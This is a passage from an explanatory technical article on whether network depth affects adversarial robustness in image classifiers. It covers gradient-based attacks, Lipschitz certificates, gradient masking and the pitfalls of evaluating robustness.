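# Network Depth and Adversarial Robustness: Are Shallower Neural Networks Harder to Fool?

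## Depth, adversarial perturbations and gradient-based attacks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Neural networks have little of it after ordinary training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested several image classifiers and found, for every image they tried, a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. Such changes can also work when the classifier receives the image through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large share still fooled the classifier.

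Many of these networks are deep, meaning they pass the input through a long series of processing steps called layers. Some researchers argue that networks with fewer layers resist adversarial changes better, while others argue that resistance requires a larger, and perhaps deeper, network.

### Layers, width and capacity

A feedforward network applies its layers one after another. With K layers, its output for an input x is

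φ(x) = φ_K( φ_{K−1}( … φ_1(x) … ) ).

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes each number through a fixed nonlinear activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, reuse one small set of weights at every position. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly.

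The depth of a network is the number of layers with trainable weights. Its width is the number of units in a layer, or of channels if the layer is convolutional. Its capacity is how complex a function it can fit, which most studies approximate by the number of parameters.

Deeper networks tend to have more parameters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of depth. In a network whose layers have 200 units each, one extra fully connected layer adds 40,000 weights and 200 biases. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied only the depth of three parts of one image classifier, and the networks it compared included some with about 20 million parameters and others with more than 80 million. A study of depth can hold width fixed and let the parameter count grow, or hold the parameter count fixed and narrow the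 layers, and the two experiments may produce different results. Depth is also counted in different ways. The classifier that Huang and colleagues started from has 34 convolutional layers by the usual count, but they describe its depth as five blocks in each of three stages, with two layers per block.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that the network gives a wrong answer for x + δ. The two standard measures of its size are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single component of x, such as a pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

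L∞ and L2 budgets are not interchangeable, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget. The colour images in CIFAR-10, a common test set, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. The usual L∞ budget for them is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every input changes by that much, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an L2 budget has to grow with the square root of the number of inputs to allow the same change per pixel.

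### Attacks that follow the gradient

To find a good perturbation, an attacker who has the network's weights can compute the input gradient: the derivative of the loss with respect to each input. Its signs tell the attacker which way to push each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

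x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y the correct label. Every input moves by the full budget, up or down.

A linear classifier with four inputs illustrates the attack. Its score is s = w · x, with weights w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), and a positive score means class A while a negative score means class B. The input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) belongs to class A and is classified correctly, with a score of 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.16 = 0.18. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so FGSM lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. With ε = 0.15, the new input is (0.45, 0.35, 0.35, 0.55) and its score is 0.225 − 0.105 + 0.070 − 0.220 = −0.03, so the classifier now predicts class B.

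The score fell by 0.21, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.15 × 1.4). No other change within the budget could have lowered it further. If the signs had been random, the four contributions would have partly cancelled, typically shifting the score by about 0.11 in either direction, which is usually too little to change the answer.

The same sum explains why images are easy to attack. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that vulnerability should rise in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √n, because designers normally set a unit's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n. Going from four inputs to the 784 pixels of an MNIST handwritten digit then multiplies the shift by 14 instead of 196.

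FGSM is exact for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.25. That classifier has no hidden layers (layers between the input and the final scores), so depth may contribute to adversarial vulnerability but cannot be its only cause.

In a network with hidden layers the gradient changes as the input moves, and one large step may overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps. Their basic iterative method, BIM, repeats

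x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 out of 255 per step, which for a budget of 8 comes to ten steps. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update but begins at a random point within the budget, and attackers often run it from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. None of these methods is certain to succeed.

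### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. The measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might fool the network on more inputs. Mądry and colleagues reported that one CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of images correctly without attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

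Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the predicted label to a wrong one. This measure and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. Suppose one network classifies 90% of clean inputs correctly and an attack succeeds on 45% of those, while a second classifies 75% correctly and the attack succeeds on 40% of those. The second network has the lower attack success rate, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 45% compared with 49.5% for the first. Comparing success rates can therefore make a less accurate shallow network seem more robust than a deep one, even if the shallow network has lower robust accuracy.

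The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. If the inner attack is weak, the trained network may not resist stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD.

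### The Lipschitz constant

Attacks can only show that a network fails. To prove that it does not, one needs a limit on how much any perturbation can do, and the Lipschitz constant supplies one. It is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where F(x) is the list of class scores. In words, it is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change anywhere in its input space.

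Call the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score the margin, M. An L2 perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by at most L · r. The worst case for the defender is that this movement divides equally between lowering the top score and raising its rival, which closes the gap by √2 · L · r. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved on this basis that no L2 perturbation shorter than

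M / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. Such a proof for a given input is a certificate. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 the safe radius is 0.21, and with the same margin and a constant of 1,000 it is 0.002. A wide margin is thus no protection by itself. In the four-input example, which has a single score, the analogous calculation is exact: the score of 0.18 divided by the sum of absolute weights, 1.4, gives 0.129, and no L∞ perturbation below that size can flip the answer.

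### Why depth might hurt and why it might help

The argument for shallow networks is that if each layer can magnify a change by some factor, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of those factors. Three layers with a factor of 2 each can magnify a change at most 8 times, and ten such layers at most 1,024 times. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced this reasoning, also noted that a small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist, since the layers may not stretch the same directions. The product also need not grow with depth. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built from layers whose factor never exceeds 1, which keeps the product from exceeding 1 at any depth. However, in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari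 (2026) proved that with normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, the constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1.

A second argument for shallowness is that a small network can only represent a simple decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, which leaves less room for isolated regions of error near the data. But a simple boundary can still run close to the data, as the linear classifier for 3s and 7s shows.

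The opposing argument is that separating classes robustly can require a more complicated boundary, and a network needs more capacity to produce one. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that a straight line separates easily. When each point is surrounded by a square containing every perturbed version of it within the budget, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a more winding boundary avoids them all. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued that a linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training point while giving different points different outputs, whereas a network with one hidden layer can if the layer has enough units.

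This second argument favours capacity, and depth is only one way to increase it. The theorem that Goodfellow and colleagues invoke requires only one sufficiently wide hidden layer, and Mądry and colleagues enlarged their networks by widening the layers. Neither argument settles whether adding layers works better or worse than adding width.

### Two meanings of "more robust"

Researchers who report that one network is more robust than another may mean that the nearest adversarial input is farther away, or that a particular attack finds adversarial inputs less often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the distance to the nearest adversarial input the local robust radius, defined as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. This radius depends only on the network and the input, while how often an attack succeeds also depends on the attack.

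*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's true adversarial risk as its average loss when the attacker always finds the worst perturbation within the budget. The network's obscurity to a given attack is this risk minus the average loss under that attack. Obscurity can be very large. For example, PixelDefend, a published defence, kept accuracy at 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, but stronger attacks reduced it to below 10%. One common source of obscurity is gradient masking, in which adversarial perturbations exist but the input gradient does not lead to them.

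If FGSM fools a shallow network less often than a deep one, the shallow network's boundary may lie farther from the data, or its gradients may be less useful to FGSM. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which. Early results on MNIST show that success rates and distortion measurements can suggest different conclusions about depth. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of test images and a multi-layer network on 89.4%, a modest advantage for depth. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion per pixel needed to bring accuracy to zero, and obtained 0.062 for a lightly regularised linear classifier against 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, which is no clear advantage for either. The networks and norms differ, so the results do not contradict each other.

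Testing a network with more attacks, and more varied ones, lowers the estimate of its robust accuracy towards the true value. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combines two versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. It counts an input as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Some classifiers resist one of these attacks almost completely, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked well.

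Certificates give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that can fool a network, and so far this bound can be quite loose. For a network without special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the smallest perturbation an attack could find was roughly eighty times the radius they could certify. Most of the gap came from overestimating the Lipschitz constant.

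## Gradient masking and what depth does to an attacker's gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to describe defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its output changes only in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, yet adversarial inputs computed on a smoothed version often fool it too.

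An attacker can get around gradient masking by training a second network, called a substitute, to imitate the target's answers. The attacker computes adversarial inputs on the substitute, whose gradients are usable, and sends them to the target. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a network they had adversarially trained with FGSM perturbations of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM computed on the target itself succeeded on 10.1% of inputs, while FGSM computed on the substitute succeeded on 38.5%. Access to the target's weights should never make an attacker less successful, so the direct attack was missing perturbations that existed. Training with perturbations of 0.3 nearly removed the difference, with success rates of 0.9% for the direct attack and 1.3% for the substitute attack. Both attacks take a single step, so these low rates are not evidence of resistance to PGD.

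### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three types of defence whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because some step of the computation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation for the broken step when computing the gradient. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 0.031, a network with the encoding had 50% accuracy in the defence's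 original evaluation and 0% under BPDA. Accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% Athalye's team measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only weak perturbations.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defence resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws, which reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

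In very long computations, gradients can vanish (shrink to nothing) or explode (grow without limit). PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the probability that a generative model assigns to it, then classifies the result. Athalye and colleagues observed that this loop, written out step by step, amounts to an extremely deep network, which can have either problem. Their attack approximated the loop's derivative instead of differentiating through every step, and it fooled the classifier on most images.

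They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed, without formal proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held.

### The gradient as a product of layers

An ordinary classifier is much shorter than an unrolled loop, but its gradient has the same structure. By the chain rule, the input gradient of a network with K layers is

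∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ ∇_z L,

where J_k is the Jacobian of layer k, meaning the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and z is the list of class scores, also called logits. Each additional layer contributes another matrix to the product. If every layer shortens the gradient to 0.7 of its length, 3 layers leave 0.34 of it and 20 layers leave about 0.0008. If every layer lengthens it by a factor of 1.3, 20 layers magnify it 190 times. Sigmoid activations, which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1, have a slope of at most 0.25. Twenty of those slopes multiply to less than 10⁻¹², although large weights can compensate.

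Batch normalization, a common kind of normalization layer, and careful choice of the initial weights largely keep the gradient's length under control. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found a second effect of depth that these measures do not remove. They use "shattered" in a different sense, to describe gradients that exist and are correct but change so fast from one input to the next that they resemble noise.

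They first demonstrated this on networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths through it, and a path contributes for a given input only if every unit along it is active. Suppose that each of two inputs activates half of the N units in a layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both, as expected if the activations were independent. The standard initialisation gives the weights a variance of 2/N. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × ½ × 2/N = 1, but multiplies the covariance between the two gradients by N × ¼ × 2/N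 = ½. After L layers the correlation is therefore 1/2^L, which is 1/8 for three layers and about one in a million for twenty.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay because part of the gradient bypasses each layer. In the simplest version, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L, which still leaves only 0.003 after 20 layers. With batch normalization added, it falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β is the weight given to each layer's own contribution. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that such a network with 100 layers has a correlation of about 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1, while the correlation in a plain 100-layer network is indistinguishable from zero.

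Decorrelated gradients can weaken FGSM, which computes one gradient and then moves the input by the whole perturbation budget. If the gradient at the end of that step is nearly uncorrelated with the gradient at the start, the step may not raise the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, so decorrelation should affect it less. A deep plain network could therefore look harder to fool than a shallow one under FGSM, even if its decision boundary is just as close to the inputs.

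It is unclear how much this happens in trained networks. The proof assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The proof also assumes that two inputs share only half of their active units in each layer, while two images that differ by a small perturbation normally share far more.

### Confident outputs and rounding

The last factor in the product, ∇_z L, depends on how confident the network is. In a network with a single logit z, a sigmoid turns z into the probability of the correct class, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to z is p − 1. As the network becomes more confident in the correct class, p approaches 1 and the derivative approaches zero.

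Mathematically, the derivative p − 1 never reaches zero, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds it to zero once z exceeds 24 × ln 2, about 16.6. Beyond that point, e^(−z) is smaller than 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds 1 + e^(−z) to exactly 1, which makes p − 1 exactly 0. Every component of the input gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

With several classes the result is less tidy. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, analysed softmax, the function that converts a list of logits into probabilities. They measured confidence by the margin

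m = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j),

where y is the correct class. In standard software the derivative for the correct class rounds to zero once m passes about 5.5 in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. The derivatives for the other classes survive until m reaches about 88. Between 16.6 and 88, a 32-bit attack therefore still receives a gradient, but a distorted one, which raises the scores of rival classes and ignores the score of the correct class.

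Barron and colleagues studied training, but attacks use the same derivative. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified rounding and underflow (the replacement of very small numbers by zero) as major reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

Margins this large can arise even when nobody is trying to defend the network. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making it more confident. In Barron and colleagues' experiments with a small network that learned modular addition, the margin levelled off at around 18, just past the 32-bit threshold, under default optimiser settings and one form of regularisation. Without the regularisation, it kept growing.

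### The rescaling argument

Croce and Hein used a construction that can change the size of the loss gradient without changing robustness. Multiplying the weights and bias of a network's last layer by a positive number α scales every logit by α, so the class with the highest logit stays the same for every input. The decision boundary does not move, and neither does the distance from any input to it. The Lipschitz certificate M / (√2 · L) is also unchanged, because the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L both scale by α.

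The loss gradient changes a great deal. With two classes and an original margin m, its length is

α · 1/(1 + e^(αm)) · ‖∇ₓm‖.

For m = 3 and α = 1, the factor in front of ‖∇ₓm‖ is 0.047. For α = 10 it is about 10⁻¹², and for α = 100 it is about 10⁻¹²⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker who uses cross-entropy would find the network with α = 100 impossible to attack, although all three networks make identical decisions.

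Croce and Hein showed the same effect in reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The released network's loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and 100 steps of PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and made the same attack far more effective.

Depth can amplify this scaling. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the weights of any layer by a positive constant multiplies the logits by that constant. If training makes the weights of every layer 10% larger, the logits grow by a factor of 1.1³ = 1.33 in a three-layer network and 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 in a twenty-layer one. A margin of 3 becomes 4 in the first network and 20 in the second. This takes the deep network past the rounding threshold, although neither network's decisions change. Batch normalization cancels the growth of the weights directly before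 it, so the effect applies mainly to networks without it.

### Small gradients and distant boundaries

FGSM, BIM and PGD under an L∞ budget use only the signs of the gradient's components. If each layer multiplies the gradient's length by 0.7, twenty layers reduce it to 0.0008 of the original, but this shrinkage alone doesn't change the attack's step. Shrinking a gradient of length 1 to 10⁻³⁸, near the limit of normal 32-bit precision, would take about 245 layers at that rate. A small gradient therefore weakens a sign-based attack only if components underflow to zero or their signs are wrong.

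Attacks whose step size depends on the gradient's length are more fragile. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-examined a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. The original evaluation used 50 steps of PGD without normalising the gradient, and robust accuracy was 77% because the steps were too small to make much progress. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

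A small gradient can also reflect real robustness. If the class scores change little compared with the margin between them throughout the neighbourhood of an input, the boundary must be far away. But the loss can also be flat at the input while the boundary is close, so the loss gradient at one point does not distinguish these cases. The margin divided by the length of the margin's own gradient is more informative, because rescaling the logits does not change it. For the four-input linear classifier, this ratio was the exact distance to the boundary. In a deep network it is an estimate, and a bad one if the gradient changes between the input and the boundary.

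*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows the difference by plotting the loss as an image moves along the loss gradient. For an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. For a robust one, it rises slowly because the boundary is farther away. For masked networks in this study, it rose sharply very near the image and then dropped, so a large step jumped over the region of high loss. One network trained on FGSM perturbations of 16/255 correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images that FGSM had altered by that amount, but its accuracy under PGD was zero. Masking can therefore come from a steep, unstable gradient as well as from a flat one.

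### Which way masking biases a comparison of depths

For any attack, measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the share of inputs for which an adversarial perturbation exists but the attack misses it. Call that share h. When someone compares a deep network with a shallow one,

measured difference = true difference + (h_deep − h_shallow).

Gradient masking cancels out of a comparison between two networks only if it affects both equally. Otherwise the comparison favors the network that masks more, and the error can be large enough to reverse the ranking. Croce and Hein tested a network by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Carmon and colleagues at nearly the same perturbation budget. Under a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, Atzmon's network kept 79.7% accuracy and Carmon's kept 61.7%. Under the full AutoAttack, they kept 40.2% and 59.5%, which put Atzmon's network 19 points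 behind instead of 18 points ahead.

Shrinking products of layer derivatives, decorrelated gradients and growing logits all suggest that a plain deep network will mask its gradients more than a plain shallow one. If so, gradient-based attacks make the deep network look more robust than it is. Studies that use these attacks and find the shallow network more robust would then understate its advantage, while the opposite finding might be due entirely to masking.

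Gradient masking can also make the shallow network look more robust than it is. Its gradients may be too small to guide an attack because its sigmoids are saturated or because it trained until its margins were very large, while skip connections and normalization layers keep the deep network's gradients usable. Activation functions can also affect masking independently of depth, and some researchers on network intrusion detection believe that ReLU causes it.

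Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that the same training method masked gradients in one architecture but not in another. They trained two convolutional networks on MNIST with differential privacy, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to limit and obscure each example's influence. With strong noise and a high clipping limit, PGD's success rate against their custom network stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. The same settings produced no such plateau against LeNet, an older standard design. The two networks differ in more than depth, so the result does not show that depth was the cause.

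Gradient masking can also lower a network's true robustness under adversarial training, because masked gradients produce weaker perturbations for the network to train on, as happened with thermometer encoding.

### Tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones; attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it; an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs; random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none; and allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate. None of these should happen when an attack works properly. With no limit, for instance, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

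Several tests change the attack's loss. The loss of Carlini and Wagner is the highest rival logit minus the correct one. It contains no exponentials and so does not saturate when the network is confident. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with this loss brought accuracy down to about 40%, without help from any other attack. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

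DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 30, 20 and 10, with the first class correct, DLR is −10/20 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

Another remedy is to rescale the logits before computing cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues divide them by the gap between the top two, which they treat as a constant when differentiating, and multiply by a factor t. The gradient shrinks if t is too small, and also if t is too large, because the softmax saturates. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their choice of t gave stronger attacks than unscaled cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss or DLR.

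More steps and more random starting points help when the attack has stopped too soon. A defence that combined several networks kept 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to 0% under 100 steps in the re-evaluation by Pintor and colleagues. Transferred perturbations and gradient-free attacks test whether the gradient itself is the problem.

AutoAttack combines several of these tests. Its two versions of PGD set their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls, then resuming from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses DLR and aims at nine different wrong classes in turn. The third test, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's scores.

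Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, cross-entropy PGD overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points compared with the best attack on the same network, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59 and targeted DLR by up to almost 12. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found the lowest robust accuracy or tied for it on all nine MNIST networks, so following the gradient was not the best strategy even for networks with sound defences.

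Pintor and colleagues instead monitored the attack while it ran. They defined six indicators, each tied to a known failure and a remedy.

| What goes wrong | What the indicator detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or numerically broken | The input gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Approximate the faulty component, or attack the logits |
| The gradient is noisy | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random samples |
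| The attack code is faulty | The attack passes through an adversarial input but returns a later, harmless one | Keep the best point found |
| The attack stops too early | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified model | The perturbed input fools the simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
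| The attack gets stuck | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

Defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the network's final layer, triggered both the first and last indicators. The original evaluation had found 95% robust accuracy, but this fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues attacked the logits directly.

### How masking escapes the tests

Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences whose robustness was overstated even though they appeared after detailed evaluation guidelines had been published. One reason is that a masked network can pass several of the usual quick checks, which are meant to save running a stronger attack. Gomes tested a defence called Feature Scatter and found that PGD without a budget limit reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should. At a budget of 8/255, PGD was more effective than FGSM, leaving 67.5% accuracy compared with 71.5%, and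 a gradient-free attack left 67%, almost the same as PGD. The clearest warning came from AutoAttack, a stronger attack, which left 39%.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an even less visible case. This form of adversarial training gives some examples more weight in the loss, which caused masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits. Gomes's checks did not flag a network trained by the same method, even though its accuracy was 66.5% under PGD and 58.5% under AutoAttack.

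The individual attacks in AutoAttack can also fail. In Pintor and colleagues' experiments, its cross-entropy attack left the distilled network's accuracy at 99%, while its DLR attack reduced it to zero. Against the defence that rejects suspicious inputs, cross-entropy was the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 3% compared with 68% under DLR. With no budget limit, the same two attacks got stuck on some images for each of six well-regarded robust classifiers. A better-adapted attack might therefore lower the published accuracies, though this result does not prove them wrong. Pintor and colleagues also point out that their six indicators detect only known failures, so an evaluation that triggers none of them does not prove robustness.

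Gomes proposed measuring the degree of masking with quantities such as the average length of the loss gradient and the angle between the FGSM direction and the perturbation that PGD finds. These measures take less computation than strong attacks and allow comparisons between networks. Gomes treats a long gradient as a sign of masking because it indicates a jagged loss, but masking in a saturated network makes the gradient vanish, so a short gradient does not rule out masking.

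Robustness scores computed without running an attack can fail for the same reason. CLEVER estimates the smallest perturbation that could fool a network. It samples gradients at random points around an input, uses the largest ones to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and divides the margin by that estimate. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a staircase function is placed in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels, which barely alters the image, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, and the resulting score makes the network look extremely robust. Replacing the vertical jumps with very steep ramps satisfies CLEVER's mathematical assumptions but makes little difference, because random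 samples will almost never land on a ramp. Goodfellow adds that saturated sigmoids can have the same effect through numerical rounding, with no warning to the user.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and that BPDA can handle staircases. It reports a test on a 121-layer image classifier. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 after coarser rounding of the pixels and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so neither transformation produced a false gain. BPDA works when the evaluator knows which component hides the gradient. A network that has learned to mask during training has no such component to replace, and using logits does not help if the saturated units lie deeper inside it. Even without masking, CLEVER only estimates a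 lower bound, and the estimate can be too high, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

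## Mathematical bounds on how sensitivity grows with depth

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is computed from its weights rather than from an attack, so gradient masking cannot distort it. But a loose bound can grow with depth even when the network's actual sensitivity does not. The oldest argument for shallow networks relies on such a bound.

### The product of layer norms

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Szegedy and colleagues could therefore bound a whole network's sensitivity by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers. For AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, they obtained norms between 2.75 and 11. Their product,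 L, is about 793,000, leaving out the normalization layers. With a margin M of 10, the certificate M / (√2 · L) would cover perturbations up to an L2 length of 0.000009, far less than the smallest possible change to one colour value in an 8-bit image.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) extends the calculation to layers that sum several inputs, as skip connections do, by adding the Lipschitz constants of the branches. A block that adds its input (constant 1) to the output of a branch with a constant of 0.5 has a constant of at most 1.5, so ten such blocks in sequence magnify a change at most 58 times.

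Huang and colleagues turned the product into a formula for random weights. Consider n layers whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. The expected Lipschitz constant is then at most

∏_{j=1…n} ( √h_{j−1} + √h_j ) · σ_j,

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the standard deviation of its weights. He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. If every layer has width h, each one contributes

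2√h · √(2/h) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The width cancels, so the result depends only on the depth. It is 23 for three layers, about 33,000 for ten and about a billion for twenty. A companion theorem for convolutions gives even larger numbers. For a 3 × 3 convolution on a 32 × 32 grid, with equal numbers of input and output channels, the factor is about 29 per layer.

Huang and colleagues correctly observe that the bound grows exponentially with depth. They take this to suggest that deeper networks are less robust, but that doesn't follow from an upper bound alone.

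### The Lipschitz constant of a wide random network

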